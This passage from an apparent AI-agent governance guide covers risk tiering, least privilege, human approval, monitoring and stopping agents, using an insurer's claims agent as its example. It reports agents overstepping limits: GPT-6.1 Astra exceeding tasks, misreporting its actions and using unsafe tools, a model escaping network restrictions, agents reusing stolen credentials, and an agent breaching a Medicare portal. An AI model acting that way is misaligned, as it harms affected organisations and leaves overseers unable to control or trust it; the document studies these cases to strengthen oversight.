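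For each new permission, an approver should ask whether it raises the largest possible loss or weakens another control. If it does either, the approver may have reason to add tests and limits even if the system stays in the same tier.

### Whether assessors agree

Apparently no one has published a test of whether different people reach the same result with any of these methods. The OCC relies on examiners' judgement. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has not been evaluated empirically, and Liu and colleagues accept that users may interpret the TrustX dimensions differently.

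Their own examples suggest that this is a real problem. The typical transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, a score the TrustX rubric reserves for systems that only read or advise. An agent with full authority to make transactions should score 3, which would make it high-risk. Liu and colleagues also expect a simple code-completion tool to be low-risk in one table but later score it as medium. In the capability framework, the final list for the research agent includes a risk from controlling a computer, although the agent cannot control one. This may be because the register's numbering changed between drafts.

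An organisation can measure agreement by having two people score the same systems separately. The simplest result is the share of systems they put in the same tier, but this can look good by chance if most systems fall into one tier. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two assessors each rate 16 of 20 systems as high-risk and the other four as medium, and they agree on 16 systems. Then pₒ is 0.80 and pₑ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so kappa is about 0.38, though 20 systems give only a rough estimate. The assessors agree much less than 80% suggests, and they should discuss the four disagreements and clarify the rubric before anyone relies on the tiers.

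### Averages, sums and single-factor rules

An average can hide one extreme score. If a system scores 3 on one of the 12 TrustX dimensions and 1 on the rest, its average is only 1.17. Adding the scores has the same problem, because the sum is the average multiplied by the number of dimensions.

Letting any single factor set the tier can give a more sensible result than adding up the scores. Suppose a simple payment agent scores 3 for autonomy, action authority and reversibility, and 1 on the other nine dimensions, for a total of 18. An advanced drafting assistant scores 2 on nine dimensions and 1 on three, for a total of 21. By total score the assistant is riskier, though it can't pay anyone or send anything outside the company. Under the single-factor rule, the payment agent is high-risk and the assistant is medium-risk.

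But the single-factor rule puts too many systems in the top tier. There are 3¹², or 531,441, possible combinations of TrustX scores. Only one is low-risk and 4,095 are medium-risk, so 99.2% are high-risk. Real systems are not spread evenly across these combinations, but none of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues describe is low-risk, and four are high-risk. If almost every system needs the strictest review, reviewers may have too little time for the systems that need it most. Liu and colleagues recognise that people may find the rule too restrictive, but argue that low scores on other factors should never cancel out a serious risk.

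The rule is also sensitive to scoring mistakes. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension, and the mistakes are independent, a system that should be medium has a 46% chance of ending up in the top tier. The same mistakes would barely change the sum of the scores.

A better rule would let only a few factors set the tier on their own. For example, the insurer could put a system in the top tier if it can cause serious or irreversible harm before a person reviews the action, or if outside content can influence a payment or a change to customer records without review. Long-term memory or several ways to send data out would not be enough by themselves. The insurer could then use the sum to decide which systems within a tier to examine first.

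### Likelihood scores without data

A likelihood score can be a guess even though it looks like a measurement. Khoo and colleagues give instructions planted on websites a likelihood of 5 out of 5, because several case studies have demonstrated the attack and the attacker needs no access to the system. Those are good reasons to take the attack seriously, but they don't show how often it will succeed. In the browser tests described earlier, the success rate depended heavily on whether attackers could revise their attempts.

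They also give accidental database deletion a likelihood of 4 because a coding agent from Replit has done it, though they describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. Another assessor could reasonably choose 2. If controls were required only for risks with a likelihood of at least 3, that choice would determine whether the developer had to add any.

Requiring minimum scores for both impact and likelihood can also exclude rare disasters. The research agent's thresholds would exclude a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 but keep one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. Multiplying the scores doesn't solve this, because a rare catastrophe (5 × 1) gets the same result as a frequent but trivial problem (1 × 5).

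Assessors should record whether each likelihood score comes from their own tests, past incidents, published cases or judgement. If they have no relevant data, they should set the tier by consequence alone. The OCC's approach makes this easier because the main factors it names do not include likelihood. Test runs without failures can later put an upper limit on the likelihood of accidental failures, but not of attacks.

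### How tiering goes wrong in practice

Agents that were tiered and approved separately can still create new risks when they are connected. TrustX gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which doesn't account for danger that may come only from the connection. Suppose one agent summarises suppliers' emails and another updates an internal price list when staff ask it to. Each could be medium-risk on its own. If a developer connects them, a supplier's email could change the prices the insurer uses to settle claims, but the group would still be rated medium-risk.

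A team may also split a system so that each part stays in a low tier. For example, it could register a model as a tool that recommends payments, then write an ordinary script that makes each recommended payment after ten minutes unless a handler objects. The model would be classified as decision support, and the script may fall outside the framework because it contains no AI. A single handler with 500 claims in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute to review each one. Crowell & Moring advise banks to ask whether the AI assists an employee or effectively makes the decision, and whether the review gives someone a meaningful opportunity to prevent a mistake.

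Splitting work between systems can also keep each one below a financial threshold. If the top tier began at £250,000 a day, a team could avoid it by running three copies of the claims agent, each able to pay out about £167,000 a day. The insurer should add together the limits of systems that do the same job. It should also assess each path from the first outside input to the final action, including any ordinary software along the way.

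The most common problem may be that somebody adds a tool to a system after it is approved. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) uses the OCC's term "scope drift" for use that moves beyond what the bank approved. The OCC's example is a system approved for internal research that later becomes customer-facing or begins to influence decisions. The National Law Review warns that a supplier can cause a similar problem by adding AI functions to a product the bank already uses. The bank may not notice that the risk has changed.

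An approval form should therefore record the tier and the exact tools, data and permissions that the assessor considered. If the claims agent's form lists "policy database, read only", anyone who gives the agent permission to change bank details can see that the approval no longer covers the system.

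## Setting permissions and placing human approval

Once an organisation knows a system's risk tier, it has to decide what the agent may do alone and what needs a person's approval. It should set permissions first, because nobody has to review an action that software already blocks. Reviewers can then concentrate on decisions that need judgement.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A deployer can tell an agent not to do something or make it unable to do it. An instruction works only as long as the model follows it, while an enforced limit, such as a spending cap in the payment software, applies regardless of what the model outputs.

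OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, show how weakly instructions can constrain a model. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved the model's October release. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in these tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

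A deployer can only add sentences to a prompt, so it is unlikely to get more reliable obedience from GPT-6.1 Astra than OpenAI did, which trained the model and could change it. The problem may also be hard to fix. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is not much use, but a very persistent one may look for a way around a limit. The press reports give no figures for how often the model overstepped.

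Enforced limits can fail too. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The agencies advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A deployer should therefore test each limit by attempting the forbidden action with the agent's credentials.

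| Rule for the claims agent | If it is only in the prompt | If software enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than £1,000 on a claim without approval | The agent may split a larger sum into two payments | The payment system adds up all payments on the claim and blocks any excess |
| Write only to the customer | A planted sentence may supply another address | The mail system uses only the address in the policy record |
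| Do not refuse a claim unfairly | The model may misjudge what is fair | Software cannot fully check this, so a person reviews refusals |

### Giving each agent its own identity

An agent needs its own account, with its own credentials and rights. Many people let an agent use their login, which is quick to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that sharing credentials makes it hard to tell who did what. If the claims agent used a handler's login, the records would show that the handler had paid hundreds of claims in a day. The agent would also have the handler's right to approve payments above £1,000, so it could approve its own requests.

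In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, also recommends giving an agent minimal privileges rather than the same privileges he has.

The insurer should record an owner and an end date for each identity. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes how poor record-keeping can leave identities in place after an organisation retires the agent, and leave unused credentials for someone else to exploit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials and shared them with one another.

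The type of credential also matters. Software often identifies itself with an API key, a long-lived password that anyone with a copy can use. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that work for one service and grant limited permissions. Some systems also require proof that the sender holds a matching secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. Organisations can do much of this with existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0 for granting access and SPIFFE for identifying running software.

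Short token lifetimes do not protect against every attack. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Someone with the signing key can make a new token when the old one expires. Cloud providers therefore have to protect the keys, while customers have to set the access rules.

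### Granting the fewest rights for the shortest time

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the rights its job requires. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) suggests limiting access by resource, data and operation. At step 4, the claims agent would be allowed only to read the one policy named in the claim from the household policy database. This right could expire when the step ends.

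Code fixes the order of the agent's eight steps, so the insurer can give each step a different credential. The web search at step 5 then could not open policy records, even if the model read a planted instruction to look for them. The credential for step 8 could allow payments on one claim, up to the approved sum and only to the account in the policy record.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set minimum rights when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. A practical starting point is the set of rights used in successful test runs. If the agent later requests more, the software can refuse and refer the case to a person. The refusal should end that part of the task, because the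 agent may otherwise try another route.

Permissions also need limits on amounts and rates. AWS points out that agents work faster and at greater scale than people, so unnecessary rights can do more harm. Suppose the claims agent normally pays £150,000 over an eight-hour day, or just under £19,000 an hour. The insurer could cap payments at £30,000 an hour. The most it could lose before someone stops a faulty agent is then:

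largest loss = hourly limit × hours until someone stops it

If that takes two and a half hours, the insurer could lose £75,000. Without the cap, the agent working at its normal pace could pay out about £156,000 in that time if every payment were £1,000. After a storm, genuine claims might exceed the cap, so a manager needs to be able to raise it through an account the agent cannot use.

Agents that run code, such as a coding agent for the insurer's developers, need a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks the code can reach. The October practices recommend discarding each sandbox after one use, which also removes any malicious file the agent left behind. They also recommend sending all network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations.

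Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Developers who find this tiresome can switch off Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. An organisation can make this less likely by maintaining a ready-made sandbox for its developers.

### What happens when an agent delegates

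A record of an agent's action should identify the agent, the run, the person or event that started the run, and whose authority the agent used. A customer's email starts a run of the claims agent, but the agent pays with the insurer's authority. The customer cannot give the agent permission to open someone else's policy.

An office assistant that works for an employee should have only the rights that both it and the employee hold. If it passes the job to other agents, each handover should keep those rights the same or reduce them. For a chain of n agents, the rule is:

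R = R(user) ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Here R(user) is the set of the employee's rights, R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of each agent's rights, and ∩ means that only rights found in every set remain.

Existing systems can break this rule. Suppose a handler who deals only with household claims asks an assistant for a customer's history. The assistant passes the request to a records agent, which can read every policy, including life insurance files with medical details. The database checks the records agent's credential and returns everything, including files the handler has no right to see. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a software vendor's post, explains that the last service often receives the middle agent's credential without the original user's limits. The rules for one agent acting for one person are more mature than those for longer chains, so NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent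 identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* recommends an explicit policy for longer chains.

The safest approach is for the token to carry the user's identity, the purpose and the limits all the way to the database. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification that aims to do this. An organisation whose software can't yet do this could forbid agents from delegating more than once, or put ordinary code between the agents to check the user's rights at each handover.

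If an agent that may pay up to £1,000 gives the same right to three others, those three can pay £3,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit, so the payment system has to count all payments against one shared allowance. A delegated right should also expire no later than the original, and withdrawing the original should cancel every right based on it.

### NIST's work on agent identity

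NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support technical standards for agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that identity and authorisation are a main focus, alongside security and communication between agents from different suppliers. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt Labs welcomed the initiative but warned that standards need to be combined with continuous testing and simulated attacks.

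The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published the same month and open for comment until 2 April, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. The project would cover staff assistants, security agents and software development. It would initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would help the insurer control its own claims agent but not recognise a customer's agent that files a claim.

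NIST used more than 600 responses to the paper to write ten design tenets, published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets include treating each agent as an accountable identity, keeping access temporary and revocable, and involving people when more is at stake. They also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet.

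NIST also finished its guidance on tokens in September, and its practices with the security agencies followed in October. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims exposed.

The tenets are still far from being a tested design. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems, but in November *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. An organisation that deploys agents now can use the tenets as a checklist, but a supplier's claim to follow them does not prove that its controls work.

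### How much work people can review

Having a person approve each of the claims agent's 4,000 daily steps, at one minute each, would take about 67 hours a day, so the insurer would need around ten people working on it full time. Having handlers spend three minutes on each of 100 selected claims instead would take five hours.

Three minutes is short, so the approval screen has to show the original evidence next to the proposed decision. At six minutes a claim, the same work would take ten hours. The insurer might select the 100 claims like this:

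| Reason for review | Claims a day |
|---|---|
| The payment is above £1,000 | 25 |
| The agent proposes a refusal | 30 |
| The bank details differ from the policy record | 15 |
| The email, photograph and call disagree | 20 |
| Random choice from all other claims | 10 |

The randomly selected claims matter because the other rules catch only problems somebody expected. If handlers kept finding serious mistakes in these claims, the insurer would need to change its selection rules.

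The approval screen should take the amount and account directly from the proposed tool call. The agent's description is less reliable, as GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports suggest. An approval should apply only to that exact action, so changing the amount or account requires a new approval. If nobody answers, the software should treat the request as refused, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automatic reply as permission.

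### Approval, later review and intervention

People can approve an agent's action in advance, intervene while the agent is working or review the action afterwards. The choice depends mainly on whether the organisation can undo the action and how fast harm could grow.

| When a person acts | Best suited to | Main weakness | Use for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Serious harm that is hard to undo | Delay, and careless approval if there are too many requests | Large payments, refusals and changed bank details |
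| After the action | Mistakes that are cheap to correct | The harm continues until someone finds it | Notes in the claims file |
| During the run | Long tasks in which harm builds up gradually | People may notice or respond too late | A sudden rise in payments |

Small payments are hard to place in this table because the insurer may never recover a wrong one, but having a person approve each one would take too long. The insurer could accept a capped loss and review a sample of payments afterwards. It could also hold each payment for four hours so that a handler could cancel it, though customers would wait slightly longer for their money.

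A refusal is easy to reverse once someone notices it was wrong, but a customer who loses a £180 claim may not bother to complain. Prior human approval is therefore a better choice for refusals than their reversibility suggests.

Human intervention is useful only if it happens fast enough. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the incident of 20 September, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run ended only about two and a half hours later. An organisation should therefore measure the time from the first wrong action until the agent has stopped. Hourly limits can keep losses small until then.

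As people gain experience with coding agents, they seem to move from approving each action towards intervening when needed. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. Newer users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. The rate of interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* explains that experienced users step in when something looks unusual.

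Experienced users may interrupt Claude Code more often because they use automatic approval, rather than because they are more careful. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so a beginner could stop it by refusing a request, while someone using automatic approval had to interrupt it. Developers also know their own projects well, so they would probably spot something odd more easily than a claims handler watching hundreds of unfamiliar cases.

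### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue means that people stop reading requests carefully after approving many of them. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a system suggests, can affect even the first case of the day. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but a well-rested handler may still accept a false fraud warning because of automation bias.

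Some of the best measurements of human approval come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93% and argues that many of these approvals are not meaningful reviews.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The rate is more informative when an organisation knows how many requests are wrong. If 75 of 500 claims are wrong and handlers approve 97% of all claims, they reject only 15, so they can catch at most a fifth of the mistakes.

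Anthropic also tested whether people would block dangerous commands. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14*, people blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did not get worse over time.

These results suggest that having ten people approve every step of the claims agent would be a poor use of their time. Each would see about 400 steps a day. If they caught 17% of the mistakes in the first 50 steps and 5% in the rest, they would catch about 6.5% of all mistakes. Handlers may do better with claims than developers do with commands, but assuming so without a test would be risky.

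Anthropic made automatic review the default for several of its plans in August. It remained optional for large business customers and those using Claude through the major cloud platforms. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agents work without interruption. A deployer should also ask how often the classifier blocks harmless actions and whether attackers who know about it can evade it.

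People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown and infers that they read plans carefully. Some users may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different feature, so the figure does not measure how well people spot dangerous plans. Still, reading one plan takes less effort than answering dozens of separate approval requests, and NIST describes similar "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue. Once a person approves a plan, the software has to block any action outside it.

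### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their normal work:

1. Collect mistakes that the agent has really made, such as a misread date or a price for the wrong product.
2. Put them into realistic claims and add a few to the queue each day.
3. Record how many the reviewers catch, and how many correct claims they wrongly reject.
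4. Have software remove the planted claims after the decision, so that no money leaves the insurer.

Suppose the insurer plants two errors a day for 25 working days, and handlers catch 30 of the 50. The catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about seven percentage points either way. The insurer also has to measure how often handlers reject correct claims, because a handler who rejected everything would catch every error.

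To detect fatigue, the insurer should compare the share of planted claims that handlers catch at the start and end of a shift. To detect automation bias, it can show the agent's recommendation for a random half of the planted claims and hide it for the rest. If handlers catch 75% without the recommendation but only 50% with it, the recommendation is making their judgement worse. In that case, handlers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's.

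The insurer should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where. It should use the results mainly to improve the process, because reviewers who fear punishment for missing an error may reject more honest claims to protect themselves.

If reviewers catch very few errors even after these changes, their approval should no longer count as a control in the framework. An agent whose reviewers catch only 5% of errors has almost as much autonomy as an unreviewed one, and should be in the same risk tier.

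### Whether human review can scale

Critics of human review argue that people cannot keep up with agents. Rojas, speaking at the event MeriTalk covered, doubted that agencies with shrinking resources could keep a person involved at every step. He preferred restricted privileges, continuous monitoring and reports from the tools. But Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be in the loop.

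They may be less far apart than they sound, since a person can take part in a process without approving each step. Enterprise Security Tech reports that government agencies recommend human involvement for high-risk actions and advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. This kind of selective review can scale much further, but only if the selection works:

share of errors caught = share of errors in the selected cases × share of those that reviewers catch

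Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the claims they examine, and the selection rules pick out 60% of the wrong claims. For the 75 wrong claims a day, the comparison is:

| Method | Hours of work a day | Wrong claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 67 | About 5 |
| Review 100 claims chosen at random | 5 | About 11 |
| Review 100 claims chosen by risk | 5 | About 32 |

The first result uses the catch rate from Anthropic's coding test, and the other two depend on the assumed 70% and 60%. The insurer can measure the 70% by planting errors. It can estimate the 60% from the ten random claims each day, which add up to 200 in 20 working days. If careful review finds 15 of those 200 wrong, the selection rules are missing about 31 wrong claims a day.

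In this example, risk-based review catches about six times as many wrong claims as step-by-step approval, in less than a tenth of the time. It still lets through about 43 wrong claims a day. Adding reviewers would not help much with the claims the rules never select. If the remaining losses are too high, the insurer should improve the agent's accuracy or lower the £1,000 limit.

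## Monitoring, re-approving after changes and reporting incidents

Even when handlers check the 100 riskiest claims, about 43 wrong claims a day reach customers. The insurer needs records to find these mistakes and trace their causes, and it has to notice quickly if they become more serious. It has also approved only the version of the system it tested, and the system will change.

### What a trace must contain

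A trace should let someone who wasn't involved work out how a failure happened. Suppose the claims agent pays £810 on a claim for £180. The bank record shows the sum and the date, but not whether the customer wrote the wrong figure, the model misread it or a shop page listed the wrong product.

*Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026) recommends an audit trail that records the prompts, outputs and human interventions at each step where AI influences a decision. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) recommends also recording the agent's goals, plans, intended tool calls and observed results. It calls for version numbers on the rules that allow or block each action, so that an auditor can check which rule applied at the time.

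| Part of the trace | Example from the claims agent | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their origin | The email, the photograph as the model received it, and a copy of each shop page | Whether the wrong figure came from outside |
| Versions | The model, prompts, speech-to-text software and payment rules in use | Whether something had recently changed |
| Outputs passed on | The fields that step 1 sent to later steps | Where the mistake entered the chain |
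| Tool calls with parameters | A request to pay £810 on a numbered claim | What the model asked for |
| Results | The payment system's reply, including any refusal | What actually happened |
| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what the screen showed | Whether the reviewer had the right evidence |

Each record needs a copy of the shop page, not just a link, because the shop may change the page the next day. It also needs the claim number and a time in the same time zone as every other record, or investigators may struggle to put events from several systems in order.

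Even a complete trace may not explain why the model misread a figure. An investigator can rerun the step with the same context, perhaps 50 times. If the mistake appears in most runs, something in the input probably causes it. If it appears only once, the error is rare, and the insurer may need a separate check to catch it.

### Privacy and storage limits

The claims agent's traces would total about a terabyte a year, assuming 6 megabytes a claim for the text, photograph and recording. Storing this is cheap, but searching very large records can be expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) for past misbehaviour by its agents.

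Privacy is a bigger constraint for the insurer. Its traces contain bank details, recorded voices and sometimes facts about a customer's health or neighbours. UK data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But deleting traces too early can destroy evidence of a failure nobody has noticed yet. In August 2026 OpenAI found an incident from June in its old records, which it could not have done if it had deleted them after 30 days.

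The insurer could keep full traces for 12 months, then delete the emails, photographs and recordings from them. It could keep the versions, tool calls, sums and approvals for six years, the usual time limit for suing over a contract in England. If a customer disputes a claim, a handler could keep the full trace of that claim for longer. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act will require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for failures that develop slowly.

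The insurer can also limit who sees what, since developers looking for technical faults rarely need a customer's name. It can keep each original file in one protected store and record in the trace a reference to the file and a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

### Measures that show trouble early

The insurer learns of most wrong decisions only when a customer complains or a handler reviews the claim, but some signs of trouble appear within minutes.

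| Measure | What a rise may mean | Example from the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refused actions | The agent is trying to exceed its permissions | Step 5 asks to open policy records |
| Retries | A tool has failed, or the agent is stuck | The agent searches for the same sofa 40 times |
| Spending | The agent is in a loop, or payments are too high | Model costs double although claims do not |
| New destinations | Data or money is going somewhere unexpected | A search query goes to an unknown website |
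| Reversals by reviewers | The agent's decisions have become worse | Handlers overturn twice as many refusals |

Syed and colleagues illustrate the danger of loops with an agent that makes 10,000 unintended calls to other software. A limit on calls would stop this agent, but counting retries can reveal the loop before it reaches the limit.

The insurer should divide these counts by the number of claims, because a storm brings more claims and so raises every count. A falling count can also be a warning. If handlers stop reversing the agent's decisions, the agent may have improved, or the handlers may have stopped reading them. The insurer can test this by planting errors and checking whether handlers catch them.

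An alert threshold that is too low produces many false alarms. Suppose software normally refuses four of the agent's actions a day, and the refusals are independent. An alert at eight refusals would go off by chance on about 19 days a year, compared with about three for an alert at ten. A single new payment destination is enough to justify an alert.

An average error rate is much less useful as a warning because it counts all errors equally. Suppose an update reduces minor mistakes but causes the agent to pay the wrong person more often:

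| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistakes a day, costing £20 each | 74 | 71 |
| Payments to the wrong person, costing £900 each | 1 | 4 |
| Share of claims with a mistake | 15% | 15% |
| Daily cost | £2,380 | £5,020 |

The cost more than doubles while the error rate stays the same. If handlers reviewed ten random claims a day, they would find a payment to the wrong person only about once every 12 days. The insurer therefore has to count each serious kind of error separately and search all claims for signs of it. For example, ordinary code can flag any bank account that receives money from two unrelated policies.

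### Why approval expires

An approver judges one combination of model, prompts, tools and data. If any of them changes, the test results may no longer apply. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that suppliers sometimes change their models without adequate notice, so a task that works today may fail after an update. They also describe "autonomy creep", in which an organisation gives agents one small task after another without reconsidering who oversees the whole.

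Some suppliers offer a dated model version that stays the same until they retire it. A deployer that uses one can choose when to test the replacement. Software can compare the live prompts, tools and permissions with the approval record every day, and block the agent if they differ. This check can't detect unannounced changes by the supplier, so the insurer should also rerun a small set of past claims every week.

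| Change | Tests it should trigger |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | All past cases, planted instructions, every modality, and tests that the old model failed |
| A developer edits a prompt | Past cases for that step, then complete runs |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | A new risk tier assessment, attempts at forbidden actions, and complete runs |
| The agent gets a new data source | A new drawing of the attack paths, planted instructions in that source, and accuracy checks |
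| A developer changes what the agent remembers | Long runs, contexts that contain mistakes, and checks for lost details |
| The speech-to-text software changes | Dates, sums and names in several accents |
| The approval screen changes | Planted errors for reviewers |

Even a short prompt edit needs some tests, since a small wording change affected prices in the experiment with competing sellers. If the tests run automatically, developers have less reason to skip them.

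### Testing a new model in the claims agent

Suppose the supplier releases a new model. The insurer keeps 500 randomly chosen past claims for which two experienced handlers have agreed the right decision. It also keeps 100 difficult cases, such as blurred photographs and planted instructions. It runs both models on all 600, with payments and letters simulated. The results for the 500 ordinary claims are:

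| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 400 | 25 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 35 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in 12, so the improvement is uncertain.

Handlers read the 25 new mistakes and find that nine are refusals of valid claims, because the new model treats small differences between the call and the email as signs of fraud. Only one of the 40 claims the update corrects had been unfairly refused, so the update would add about eight unfair refusals a day. Handlers review every refusal, but if they catch 70% of the mistakes, two or three a day would still reach customers.

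The insurer should therefore reject the update for now. Its developers might edit the prompt for step 6 and rerun all 600 cases, but a prompt adjusted until it passes these cases may do worse on others, so the final test should use claims the developers have never seen.

Past claims are also hard to replay exactly. The insurer can supply the shop pages stored in the old traces, but the new model may run different searches. Testers should mark those cases and run them with live search. If the new model passes, it can first propose decisions on live claims without carrying them out, then handle 25 claims a day with a lower payment limit. The insurer should keep the old version ready for as long as the supplier offers it.

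### Stopping the agent

Any claims handler should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. Stopping it by mistake may delay some claims by a few hours, but waiting too long to stop it could cost tens of thousands of pounds. Restarting it should require approval from the agent's owner and from someone who did not build it.

Khan and colleagues recommend containing a problem in stages, so that staff don't disable more than necessary. The insurer might use three:

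- Pause payments: software blocks the payment tool, but the agent continues to assess claims.
- Stop new claims: the agent finishes its current claims and accepts no others.
- Stop everything: software cancels the agent's credentials and ends every run.

The last stage is appropriate if an outsider may be controlling the agent. Each stage has to work through software the agent can't change, because the agent may not follow a message telling it to stop.

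If the agent handles 500 claims in eight hours and each takes five minutes, about five are in progress at any moment. The most dangerous is a claim whose payment has reached the bank but isn't recorded in the claims file, since a restarted agent might pay it again. To prevent this, the insurer can give each payment a unique number and have the payment system reject repeats. After a stop, ordinary code should compare the bank records, outgoing mail and claims file, and a handler should complete or reverse anything unfinished.

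Claims still have to be handled while the agent is stopped. At 12 minutes a claim, handling 500 claims by hand takes 100 hours a day, or about 13 people. Four handlers would leave 340 claims unanswered each day, and 1,700 after a working week. The insurer needs a plan for borrowing staff and handling urgent claims first. An insurer that has let most of its experienced handlers go may not have enough staff to stop its agent.

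For a system in the top tier, the insurer could rehearse a stop every three months and after adding any tool, with at least one rehearsal a year outside office hours. Staff should measure the time from the first alert to the agent's last action. If that time is 20 minutes, the cap of £30,000 an hour limits the loss in those 20 minutes to £10,000.

### The Australian Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran on an experimental model that did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to use published statistics to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server and retrieved internal files and aggregate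 statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

The dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) and from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack | 55 |
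| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 93 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

The Australian documents date the access to 19 June, because it was already early morning there.

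At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to learn more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. OpenAI's first report, an email sent 29 days after it recorded the incident, was still incomplete. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

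The government also lost time, because OpenAI wrote to an address for security tips from the public and staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and a briefing for its minister said it had no regulatory implications. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, so Services Australia's own monitoring may have been inadequate.

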